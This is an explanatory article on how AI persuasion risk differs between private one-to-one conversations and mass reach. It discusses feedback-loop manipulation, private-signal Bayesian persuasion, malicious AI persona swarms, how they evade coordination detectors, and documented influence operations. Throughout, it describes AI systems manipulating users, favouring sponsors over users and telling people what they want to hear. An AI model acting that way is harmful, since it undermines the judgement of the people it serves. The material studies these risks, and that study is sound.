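# Persuasive AI for one user and for mass audiences: how reach changes the risk

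## What changes when persuasion moves from one person to many

In AI persuasion, an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people believe or do through the text, images or speech it produces. Most current concern is about large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can argue for almost any position and answer objections to it. A political campaign can use such a model to write one advertisement for a whole country, to talk privately with a single voter, or to hold separate private conversations with several million voters at once. Companies also build these models into assistants, companions and coaches that serve one person for months or years and remember what that person has told them.

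The usual distinction between speaking to one person and speaking to a crowd fits persuasive AI badly, and it was never clear-cut. In *One-to-One and One-to-Many Dichotomy*, Balbi and Kittler (2016) tried to divide Western history into eras in which one form or the other prevailed, and gave up. In classical Athens, citizens first argued face to face over a proposed law posted on a white board in the market square, then heard speeches and voted on it in the assembly. A conversational AI product can be both a private conversation and a mass medium. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft Asia created in 2014, had reached 660 million users by 2020, all of them in one-on-one chats.

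### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat coercion, exploitation and persuasion as kinds of influence. Coercion uses threats or incentives a person cannot refuse, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which plays on cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide. Deception is manipulation that works by producing a false belief. Someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan may be manipulating the friend without deceiving them.

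Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use nearly the same scheme but put more weight on concealment. They distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by whether the person understands how and why their view changed. Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for the rational kind. The wider sense, which includes manipulation, is more practical for experiments because a model told to change someone's mind will probably mix both kinds.

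In practice, manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames a client's body in the same session. A speaker who states only true facts, but leaves out those that favour the other side, is even harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes continuing disagreement among researchers over how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so any count of manipulated people depends on a contested judgement. Most experiments instead report how many people changed their answer to a question. That count avoids the judgement, but it includes people who heard a good argument and were right to change their minds.

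Intent is a separate difficulty because researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that deception between people normally involves a speaker who wants the listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false. Burtell and Woodside drop this requirement and count any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs as persuasion. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had long conversations with the company's LaMDA model and concluded in 2022 that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted him to believe. Jones and Bergen use a narrower term, strategic deception, for a system that can produce true statements but produces false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them.

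When comparing reach, it often helps more to ask about the intentions of the operator, the person or organisation that deploys a system and sets its instructions. A campaign's operator has an aim, but an assistant may push its users in a direction that nobody chose.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation does process harm even when it fails, because it tries to get around a person's judgement. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The paper adds that a low level of harm to each individual may amount to a large harm to society, which is why audience size matters.

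### Five arrangements

Broadcast persuasion sends one message, or a few versions of it, to many people who cannot answer it directly. Targeted advertising also uses static messages (fixed texts, images or videos) but chooses among them by personalisation, which means tailoring content to known facts about the recipient. Mass one-to-one persuasion is many private conversations run at once for a single operator or developer. Coordinated AI personas are AI-run accounts that pose as separate people and pursue one goal. A personal system is an assistant, companion or coach that serves one user over time.

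| Arrangement | Who controls the content | What the system knows about the listener | Can the listener reply? | Who else can see the exchange | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | The sender, in advance | Nothing about the individual | Not directly | The whole audience, including opponents and reporters | The sender's |
| Targeted advertising | The advertiser writes it; a platform decides who gets which version | Age, location, interests, past behaviour | Not directly | The platform and others in the target group | The advertiser's and the platform's |
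| Mass one-to-one persuasion | The operator sets the goal; the model writes each reply | What the person says, plus any data the operator supplies | Yes, in private | Usually only the operator and the developer | The operator's |
| Coordinated AI personas in a shared forum | A hidden operator sets the goal; the accounts write the posts | Public posts and reactions | Yes, in public | Everyone in the forum sees the posts; few can see the coordination | The hidden operator's |
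| Personal system | The developer through training, the operator through instructions, the user through requests | Often months of conversation | Yes, repeatedly | Usually only the company that runs it | The user's in principle, sometimes also the company's or an advertiser's |

Being able to reply lets the listener object or ask for evidence, but the replies also help the persuader. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that a system can adjust its strategy to each answer and, over a long series of conversations, move someone in steps too small to notice. They add that no human reviews most of these exchanges. When a television advertisement makes a false claim, the candidate's opponents see it at about the same time as the voters and can challenge it. Nobody outside a private chat can correct a false claim made there unless the user shows it to someone.

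Coordinated personas are a difficult case because their posts are public but their coordination is hidden. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social dynamics. People tend to conform to the views around them, as Burtell and Woodside point out, so a faked majority can shift opinion even if no single post is persuasive. The word "swarm" has no settled definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves it for agents that keep partly persistent identities, adapt to feedback and act with some autonomy. That definition excludes fake accounts that people still largely direct, and the same work treats wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms as unproven.

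Conflicts of interest are most sensitive in a personal system, because its user has reason to take what it says as advice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) singles out manipulation that favours the AI, its designers or a third party over the user. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and gets the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention. Many companies have already begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations, though in less intimate forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

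The last row also overlaps with mass one-to-one persuasion. An assistant with a hundred million users is a personal system to each of them, but its developer can alter all of those relationships with one change to the model or its instructions.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message can persuade only the people it reaches. This idea is a central part of political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, which treats opinion change as two steps. A person first receives a message, which means both encountering and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. Zaller (2012) acknowledges in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the idea was older than the book. His contribution was to combine it with other findings about public opinion in a single model.

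Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* sets out the book's axioms for students. One is that the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. Another is that people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Attentive voters therefore meet many campaign messages but recognise the hostile ones, while inattentive voters would accept more of them but meet few.

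AI conversation changes both steps. A campaign chatbot has to get a voter to start talking, which is harder than showing an advertisement to a television viewer. Once the voter is talking, the chatbot can rephrase an argument until the voter understands it. A personal system has little trouble starting a conversation, because its users come to it with their own questions.

Persuasion also depends on what else a person hears. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the two-step model to citizens who receive two opposing streams of messages, as they normally do in an election. A private conversation may contain only one stream unless the user raises the other side.

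The third step in Zaller's full model concerns measurement. When people answer a survey question, they average over the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. An answer given five minutes after a conversation may therefore partly reflect how recent the conversation was. Zaller later conceded another limit. He still thought the core of the model was sound, but he cited work by Gabriel Lenz. Lenz found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on issues and then give those positions little weight in political choices, which makes a changed survey answer weaker evidence of influence than a changed vote.

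### Counting changed minds

Reception and acceptance can go into a simple multiplication:

**people changed = audience × share exposed × per-person effect × share of the effect that lasts**

The audience is everyone the operator could try to reach. Exposure is whether, and how often, a person encounters the message or conversation. The per-person effect is the average change among those exposed, usually measured in percentage points against a control group that saw something unrelated. The lasting share is the fraction of that effect that remains later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which support for one immigration policy rose by about 13 points immediately after persuasion and was still about 5 points higher some five weeks later, a lasting share of roughly 0.4.

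This invented example leaves out that last factor. An advertisement reaches ten million people and raises support for a proposal among them by 0.1 percentage points. A chatbot talks to 100,000 people and raises their support by 10 points.

- Advertisement: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 people changed
- Chatbot: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000 people changed

The two campaigns change the same number of minds, so they would have the same effect on the count in a national referendum. The advertisement changes one viewer in a thousand, and those viewers are scattered across the country. The chatbot changes one user in ten, so if its users are mostly lonely, ill or in debt, the harm falls on people with little capacity to cope with it. If the content was manipulative, the advertisement did process harm to ten million people and the chatbot to 100,000.

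Anyone can read the advertisement, but its effect is so small that almost nobody could measure it. With support near 50 per cent, a simple randomised experiment would need about four million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.1-point effect at the usual level of statistical significance. A similar experiment would need only about 400 people in each group to detect the chatbot's 10-point effect. But the chatbot's messages are kept in private logs, so an outside researcher may not know that there is anything to test.

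The multiplication leaves out the effects of rival campaigns and of people repeating an argument to their friends. Its factors also depend on one another. People who volunteer to talk to a political chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than those who ignore it, so an effect measured on volunteers can't be assumed to hold for a whole electorate.

Those who see private conversation as the greater danger expect it to have a large and lasting effect on each person, while those who fear mass reach think a small effect is enough if the audience is an entire electorate. A third concern, which multiplying audience size by effect per person does not capture, is that one party may be able to choose the direction in which everyone is persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that even when both sides of a contest have equal access to the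 best systems, power could flow to the companies that supply them. Sceptics reply that, because attention is scarce, the share of people exposed is usually so small and so expensive to raise that the other factors hardly matter yet.

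## The view that private conversation is the greater danger

Burtell and Woodside argue for this view by contrasting private conversation with celebrity advertising. A company that hires a film star can't shoot hundreds of different advertisements, so every viewer gets much the same one. A virtual romantic partner talks to one user and can fit the message to that person. In their political example, a user has just watched a debate between two candidates. The virtual partner asks what the user thought of it, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. Asking lets the partner learn which doubts the user already has, while the makers of an attack advertisement have to guess.

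A chatbot also never gets tired. It can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, and its developer can apply what worked on thousands of earlier users. Burtell and Woodside contrast a doctor, who may see a patient every few months, with an AI system that can remind the patient to exercise as often as is effective. They also cite an in-house study of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose developers designed it to maximise the number of conversational turns per session. It averaged 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside nevertheless leave open whether AI will become more persuasive than people. A chatbot has no body and can't recommend a restaurant from the experience of eating there, and users may distrust the company or government behind it.

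### The feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, describes a mechanism in which a system tries to influence a user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. He points out that people usually call this process a conversation. His model comes from control theory, the engineering of systems that steer towards a target. In a heated house, the owner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a thermostat turns the heating up or down. In a persuasive conversation, the target is whatever a sponsor or government wants the user to do. The user's replies take the place of the thermometer reading, and the language model adjusts its tactics as the thermostat adjusts the heating.

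Suppose a pension company runs a chatbot to win over savers from its rivals. The chatbot first claims that the company's fund has grown faster than the saver's current one. The saver replies that this may be true, but the last time he moved his pension it took months. Because he hasn't disputed the growth figures, the chatbot treats the paperwork as his objection, drops the subject of growth and offers to fill in the forms. A brochure couldn't have changed its argument in response to his reply. If he then asks about fees, the chatbot has a new objection to address and a record that convenience matters to him. It doesn't distinguish good reasons for refusing from bad ones, so even if high fees are a sound reason to stay with his current fund, it will try to talk him out of that objection too.

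Rosenberg likens current influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". He acknowledges that human salespeople already adjust their pitch to the customer, but he expects AI systems to read emotions better and to record which arguments work on each person. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, adds that a platform can change the character it presents while keeping the same record. A user might meet a virtual shop assistant in the morning and a virtual fitness trainer in the evening and assume they are unrelated, although both draw on the same record of what has persuaded her before.

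The thermostat comparison makes the loop look more reliable than it is. A thermometer measures temperature directly, but a chatbot has only what the user chooses to write. People can also leave the conversation, and they sometimes agree just to end it. Rosenberg answers partly that cameras and headsets will track faces, voices and pupils, which a text chatbot can't do. He supports his case with engineering analogies and imagined scenes, but doesn't measure how much the loop adds.

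Social media feeds also have this loop, since they track what people click on and change what they show them. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a conversational model can write a new justification or restate an argument to suit the user's latest message. The paper presents this tighter loop as a hypothesis about design and does not claim to have shown a larger effect.

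### Time with the listener

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes raises a similar worry, though she starts out more sceptical. She doubts that brief persuasion has much effect. Political canvassing in the United States appears to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She also argues that humans evolved among people who stood to gain by manipulating them, so there should be few easy tricks left to find.

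In her account, existing campaigns lack personalised time with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do, and they spend far longer at it. No campaign can pay a human to spend every evening with each voter, but an AI companion or assistant could do so. It would not need superhuman skill, since she compares it to "an opinionated and charismatic spouse". Even an effect that fades within weeks could last for years if the user trusts the system above other sources and keeps coming back before the effect wears off.

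Barnes thought developers would find it easy to train models to persuade. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions, though she doubted that these immediate reports were a good guide to lasting belief. She also warned that training a model on customer approval tends to produce one that tells customers what they want to hear.

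She considered an AI companion that, after some months, would have an even chance of forming an emotional bond with a given user and influencing that user's opinions as much as a charismatic partner would. She gave a 30 per cent chance that such a companion would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and the same chance for a comparably trusted assistant. She gave 15 per cent to a system that would have an even chance of becoming someone's most trusted source, at least for a few days, even after the person was warned that it might be lying. She called these numbers "very made-up" and judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes.

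### No audience to object

A candidate can't promise farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones at a public meeting, because both groups would hear. In separate private chats, the contradiction can go unnoticed until a farmer talks to a shopper. Rosenberg also expects AI agents to cite more information than a user could verify during the conversation, whereas in a hall full of people somebody might know the subject. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) notes that US courts forbid prosecutors from talking privately to individual jurors.

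Having no audience may also put the persuader at a disadvantage. Burtell and Woodside consider it an open question whether people feel pressure to conform in a private chat with an AI. If they don't, a private persuader lacks the pressure that a cheering crowd, real or fake, puts on a listener.

### What private messages are worth to a sender

Economists have studied the value of privacy to a persuader in a setting without charm, fatigue or emotional attachment. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses which tests and witnesses to use but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose them and updates her beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule. She may still convict 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty, because the prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates the guilty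 and also incriminates some of the innocent.

A sender with several listeners can make one public announcement or send each person a private message. Being able to send private messages cannot leave the sender worse off, because it could send everyone the same one. *Persuading Voters* (2019) defines a public signal as the special case in which all voters receive the same private message.

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives an example of how large the advantage can be. A government wants a committee of three to approve a ban on cars on certain days, whether the ban is good or bad, and two votes are enough. Everyone starts out believing that the ban is good with probability 0.3, and each member approves it if they think that probability is at least one half. If the government says nothing, the ban fails, and if it reveals the truth, the ban passes 30 per cent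 of the time.

Take the public message first. The government recommends approval whenever the ban is good, since holding back would only cost it votes. When the ban is bad, it recommends approval with some probability *q*. A member who hears "yes" then believes that

P(good | yes) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This is at least one half only if 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, so *q* can be at most 3/7. At that maximum, the ban passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.60.

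Bayes' rule sets the same limit for each member in the private case. The joint probability that the ban is bad and a given member votes for it can't exceed 0.3, or that member would stop trusting a "yes". Across three members, these probabilities add up to at most 0.9. A public message misleads all three members at once, so it wins approval for a bad ban with probability 0.9 / 3 = 0.30. But a majority needs only two votes, so private messages that mislead exactly two members at a time raise that probability to 0.9 / 2 = 0.45.

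To reach that ceiling, the government sends all three members "yes" when the ban is good. When the ban is bad, there is a 9/14 chance that the government picks two members at random, sends them "yes" and sends the third "no"; otherwise it sends all three "no". Each member has a two-thirds chance of being in the chosen pair, so each hears "yes" about a bad ban with probability 9/14 × 2/3 = 3/7, as before. The ban now passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

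| Per 1,000 proposals | One public message | Private messages, coordinated | Private messages, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and approved | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Bad and approved | 300 | 450 | about 276 |
| Approved in all | 600 | 750 | about 576 |

In the last column, the government sends each member a separate private message with the same 3/7 chance of a false "yes", without coordinating the messages. Sometimes it misleads all three members, one more than it needs, and often it misleads only one, which achieves nothing, so overall it does slightly worse than with a public announcement. The gain from private messages therefore comes from coordinating who receives the false one, which requires a single operator behind all the conversations.

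This limits how much the example supports the wider view. With only one listener, private and public messages are the same, so the model gives no reason to fear a personal system that acts alone. Nobody in the model replies, so a targeted advertiser could use the same scheme with static messages, provided each voter saw only one version. The mathematics therefore supports the worry about privacy but is not evidence for or against Rosenberg's loop.

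The size of the advantage depends on what the sender wants. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a seller with many potential buyers. If each extra buyer is worth more to the seller than the last, the seller does best by sending the positive recommendations together as far as possible. With identical buyers, this amounts to a public announcement. By contrast, *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) constructs a seven-voter election in which the sender's candidate is certain to win with private messages but has no chance with public ones.

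### When the voters compare notes

The 75 per cent result depends on strong assumptions. The voters share the same starting belief and know the sender's strategy, including how often it misleads them. The sender can't change that strategy after learning the truth. Each voter acts only on their own message. Real campaigns don't disclose their strategy for misleading people, and a voter who underestimates the bias is easier to fool than the voter in the model. So 75 per cent is not an upper limit on what a dishonest sender could achieve.

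If the members do compare notes, the scheme fails. The government never sends "no" about a good ban, so a single "no" proves that the ban is bad. When all three share their messages, only good bans pass, and approval falls to 30 per cent, half of what the public message would have achieved. If just two of the three talk, a bad ban passes only if the government happened to mislead both of them, and total approval falls to 45 per cent.

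A sender that expects some recipients to share their messages can limit the damage. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with three buyers, one of whom is very cautious and usually gets a discouraging advertisement when the product is bad. If that buyer always posts the message on social media, the seller's expected payoff from a bad product drops from about 0.9 to 0.002. The seller can raise it to about 0.22 by sending some discouraging messages at random even when the product is good, so that one leaked message is only weak evidence of a bad product. This protection becomes less effective as more messages leak. For some kinds of payoff, once each person sees a number of leaked messages roughly proportional to the logarithm of the audience size, a sender guarding against the worst possible leaks does no better than it would with a public announcement. Because the logarithm grows very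 slowly, even a huge audience would not need to share much to remove the advantage of private messages.

Voters could also protect themselves without talking, by asking when their own vote would decide the outcome. Under the private scheme, a good ban gets three votes, so no single vote decides it. A member who hears "yes" casts the deciding vote only when the ban is bad, and so should vote against it. Kerman and colleagues show that, unless the rule requires unanimity, a sender facing voters who reason like this does best with a scheme in which no single vote is decisive. In a committee of three, the sender tells everyone "yes" or everyone "no", and the chance of approval returns to 60 per cent.

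In large elections the same kind of reasoning can help the sender. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study voters who also have some independent information. Without interference, a large electorate of such voters almost always chooses the policy it would choose if everyone knew the truth. Extra messages that are public or independent of one another don't change that, but coordinated private messages can produce any outcome, including the opposite one. The sender usually tells everyone the truth. Occasionally it sends nearly everyone a useless message and a few people the reverse of the truth. Voters know that their vote matters only in a close race, and that a close race suggests the information was bad, so a voter whose message favours one policy takes it as evidence for the other. Heese and Lauermann prove that voting this way can be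 an equilibrium, meaning no voter gains by changing course alone, but they don't prove that an electorate would settle into it.

### What the view predicts

If the feedback loop matters, a conversation should change more minds than a fixed message that makes the same points, and much of that advantage should disappear when the model can't see the replies. The effect should grow with the number of exchanges, and grow further if the system remembers what worked last time. Personal data should help, but the loop could work without it because a chatbot can learn a good deal by asking. Barnes's argument implies more specifically that months with a trusted assistant will have a large effect, while one short chat will have little. A large effect from a ten-minute conversation would contradict her doubts about brief persuasion and suggest that private conversation is more dangerous than she expected.

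The model of private signals instead predicts that one operator will give people conflicting advice about the same proposal. In the committee example, the government tells the truth to the one person whose vote it doesn't need. An investigator could look for conflicting answers by asking a campaign's chatbot the same question from many accounts, although an operator that expected such a test could vary the answers randomly enough to make the pattern hard to find.

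## The view that mass reach is the greater danger

In the committee example, the government gained by keeping its listeners apart. Schroeder and 21 co-authors worry about the opposite situation, in which people constantly watch one another and many of those they watch are fake. They argue that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that join online communities, win followers and gradually make a minority opinion look widely held.

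### What would count as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents have persistent identities and memories. They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need little human oversight, and they can work across several platforms. In contrast, older botnets mostly repeat similar material on a schedule to push a topic up the rankings.

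The paper names five advances that could make such systems possible. First, an operator could change the story that thousands of personas tell while each persona adapts it to local conditions. Second, agents can map a social network and find the communities most open to a message. Third, they imitate people well enough to pass as separate individuals. Fourth, they could test millions of small variations and spread whichever ones work, which is Rosenberg's feedback loop applied to a crowd instead of one listener. Fifth, because agents can run continuously, they could stay in a community long enough to alter its vocabulary and sense of identity. The paper argues that these advances would remove limits of cost and speed that held back human-run efforts such as the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

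### Why agreement persuades

Counting how many people believe a claim is often sensible. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an honest witness is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. Five independent witnesses, each doubling the odds, raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent. But five accounts run by an operator who would post the claim whether or not it was true provide no evidence, so the reader should stay at 50 per cent. A reader whose only mistake is to take those accounts for independent people will put the probability at about 97 per cent.

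People do seem to make this mistake. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent sources or from one source that others had repeated. But in UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), Connor Desai reports that people recognise a true consensus better after someone explains where the information came from and how the original sources reached their conclusions. Such an explanation helps much less when an operator hides the common source than when five newspapers openly cite the same study.

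Groups of AI agents can produce similar pressure even in a laboratory. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found that talking to several agents shifted people's opinions further, and made them feel more pressure to conform, than talking to fewer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three agents. On factual questions, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant from the start, and slowest when only one did. On value questions, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The design doesn't isolate the effect of numbers, though, because three disagreeing agents also give more opposing arguments than one.

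*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), a simulation study, reports no reliable advantage from spreading a message across many sources once exposure was equal. This gives some reason to doubt that the number of sources matters in itself, but the audience consisted of AI agents, so the result may not carry over to people. If it did, a swarm of accounts would owe its influence to posting more often, which a single account could also do.

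Fake members may also disrupt a group without leading it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had participants describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, swapping descriptions with random partners. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied about 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions, but agreement across the group was 23 per cent lower than among humans alone. The group settled firmly on the agents' way of describing the shape only when agents made up three-quarters of it. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, then accepted it as it came closer to the group norm. Nobody had a stake in how to describe the shape, so people might resist for longer over abortion or immigration.

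### What a private conversation lacks

An assistant can tell its user that most people agree with it, but the user has only the assistant's claim to go on, whereas in a forum she can see the posts and likes herself. A company could put several AI characters into one private chat, which Lee and Lee call "consensus theater", but the user would still know that one company supplied them all. When the agents in the experiment sounded scripted or repetitive, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly.

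Public messages can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard something, everyone knows that everyone has heard it, and so on. For example, forty tenants might each be willing to withhold rent only if most of the others will. A chatbot could privately convince all forty that the landlord is overcharging them and still not start a rent strike, because no tenant would know that the others were convinced. A notice in the lobby might start one without changing anyone's opinion of the landlord. Protests, boycotts and the acceptance of an election result depend heavily on this kind of coordination, while a secret ballot depends on it less. Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated doubts about electoral commissions or courts could make it seem acceptable to postpone a vote or reject its outcome.

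A social media post is less public than a notice in a lobby, since each user sees a different feed. View counts partly make up for this by showing each viewer that many others have watched, but they are easy to fake. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), Russian operators used bots to inflate the counts on false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. The posts included AI-made clips of Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats.

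### Harm without a changed opinion

Some of the harms in the swarm paper don't require the operator to persuade the public of anything. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician, who might withdraw from public life before anyone showed that the abuse was organised. Personas could also give separate communities incompatible accounts of events, making it harder for them to agree on anything. People who learn that much of what they read is fake may then stop trusting real strangers and retreat to private groups. Schroeder and colleagues say these risks depend on how platforms rank and reward content. They also acknowledge that the same distrust could send readers back to accountable news outlets.

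Fake public material can also reach private conversations. A network of pro-Kremlin websites known as Pravda duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, and the swarm paper infers that its main audience is the software that gathers training data for language models. Jessica Brandt describes a faster route in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). On 20 October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and within two weeks AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated its falsehoods. A user who had never seen the video could get the accusation from an assistant, without the signs that might have made a social media post look suspicious.

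### What known campaigns have achieved

AI companies see some influence operations while their operators are still preparing them. Three recent reports together cover 15 operations: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026); OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), on two campaigns from China; and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The companies rate most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Category Four means the content has reached mainstream media.

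| Operation | Source | Use of AI | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | OpenAI, February | Articles and comments in Spanish | A few hundred followers per Facebook page; some articles ran on regional news sites | Low Four |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | OpenAI, February | Articles and posts, many under the name of a scholar who seems not to exist | About 3,000 followers for one page; articles ran on African news sites | Low Four |
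| Content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | OpenAI, February | Posts, translations and batches of comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High Three |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI, February | Editing of progress reports; the model refused to plan a campaign against Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | At most 108 views for any meme found on one art site; single-digit views for videos | Not rated |
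| Two Chinese campaigns, on US data centres and on tariffs | OpenAI, June | Comments, images and cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts | One |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts; number of listeners unknown | Four |
| French advertising agency's fake newsrooms | Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 websites | Little observable engagement | Two |
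| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Anthropic | Voter targeting, a fake news site and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of artificial views and likes by the operator's own count; no sign of spread to real communities | Two |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Articles, captions and voice-over scripts | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; some text went out on air | Not rated |
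| Three Iranian state bodies | Anthropic | Manuals, personas and messages in six languages | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards carried the content; audience unknown | Three |
| Fake news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League | Anthropic | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels; no evidence of a wider audience | Three |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic | Impersonation of an activist in live chats; profiles of people inside Iran | One false headline went to more than 30 contacts; total audience unknown | Two |
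| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Batches of 50 tweets | No real audience found | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | Reports, files on politicians and ghost-written UN testimony | About 300 fake accounts on several platforms; real audience unconfirmed | Three |

The scale measures how far content travels, so even a Category Four rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. None of the three reports demonstrates a shift in opinion or votes. The effects may have been more serious for the people under attack. The Chinese progress reports claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of this, but it found that X had restricted one target's account. The same effort looks weak as mass persuasion, even by its own figures. One unit counted more than 50,000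 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six accounts each posted one of them. The tweet with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the one with 57 views came from an account with 827 followers. AI made the text easy to produce for both accounts, but it didn't give the smaller one an audience. Anthropic likewise found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content by radio and television. So far, the evidence supports the fear of mass reach mainly in its older form, in which a broadcaster with an established audience uses AI to produce more material.

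These reports probably understate what operators can do. Each company sees only how its own models are used, the most careful operators may have escaped notice, and Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

### Can the public find the fakes?

The main reply to the swarm argument is that public campaigns leave evidence outsiders can find. The French agency's websites looked independent until they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, tipped off Anthropic about the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and Meta gave OpenAI the lead on the pro-Russian commentary in Africa. Opponents can also answer a false claim in public, as they can with a television advertisement.

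Schroeder and colleagues respond that detectors mostly look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Varied, human-like personas would be harder to detect this way, and a stricter detector would wrongly flag more genuine grassroots movements, which also post in bursts. They therefore expect an arms race. They don't think anyone can prevent manipulation altogether, so they aim to make it costlier and riskier for the operator.

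One discontinued experiment offers some support for this view. Researchers ran covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the accounts' comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them in March 2025, after it had ended. The case shows that AI accounts can go unnoticed among attentive readers, but the researchers weren't trying to fake a majority, so it doesn't show that a large coordinated group could go unnoticed too.

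Exposing a campaign also doesn't fully undo its harm. A fact-check may refute a claim and still leave readers thinking that many people believe it. Some operators may want to be discovered, because proof that a forum was full of fake accounts gives its members a reason to distrust one another.

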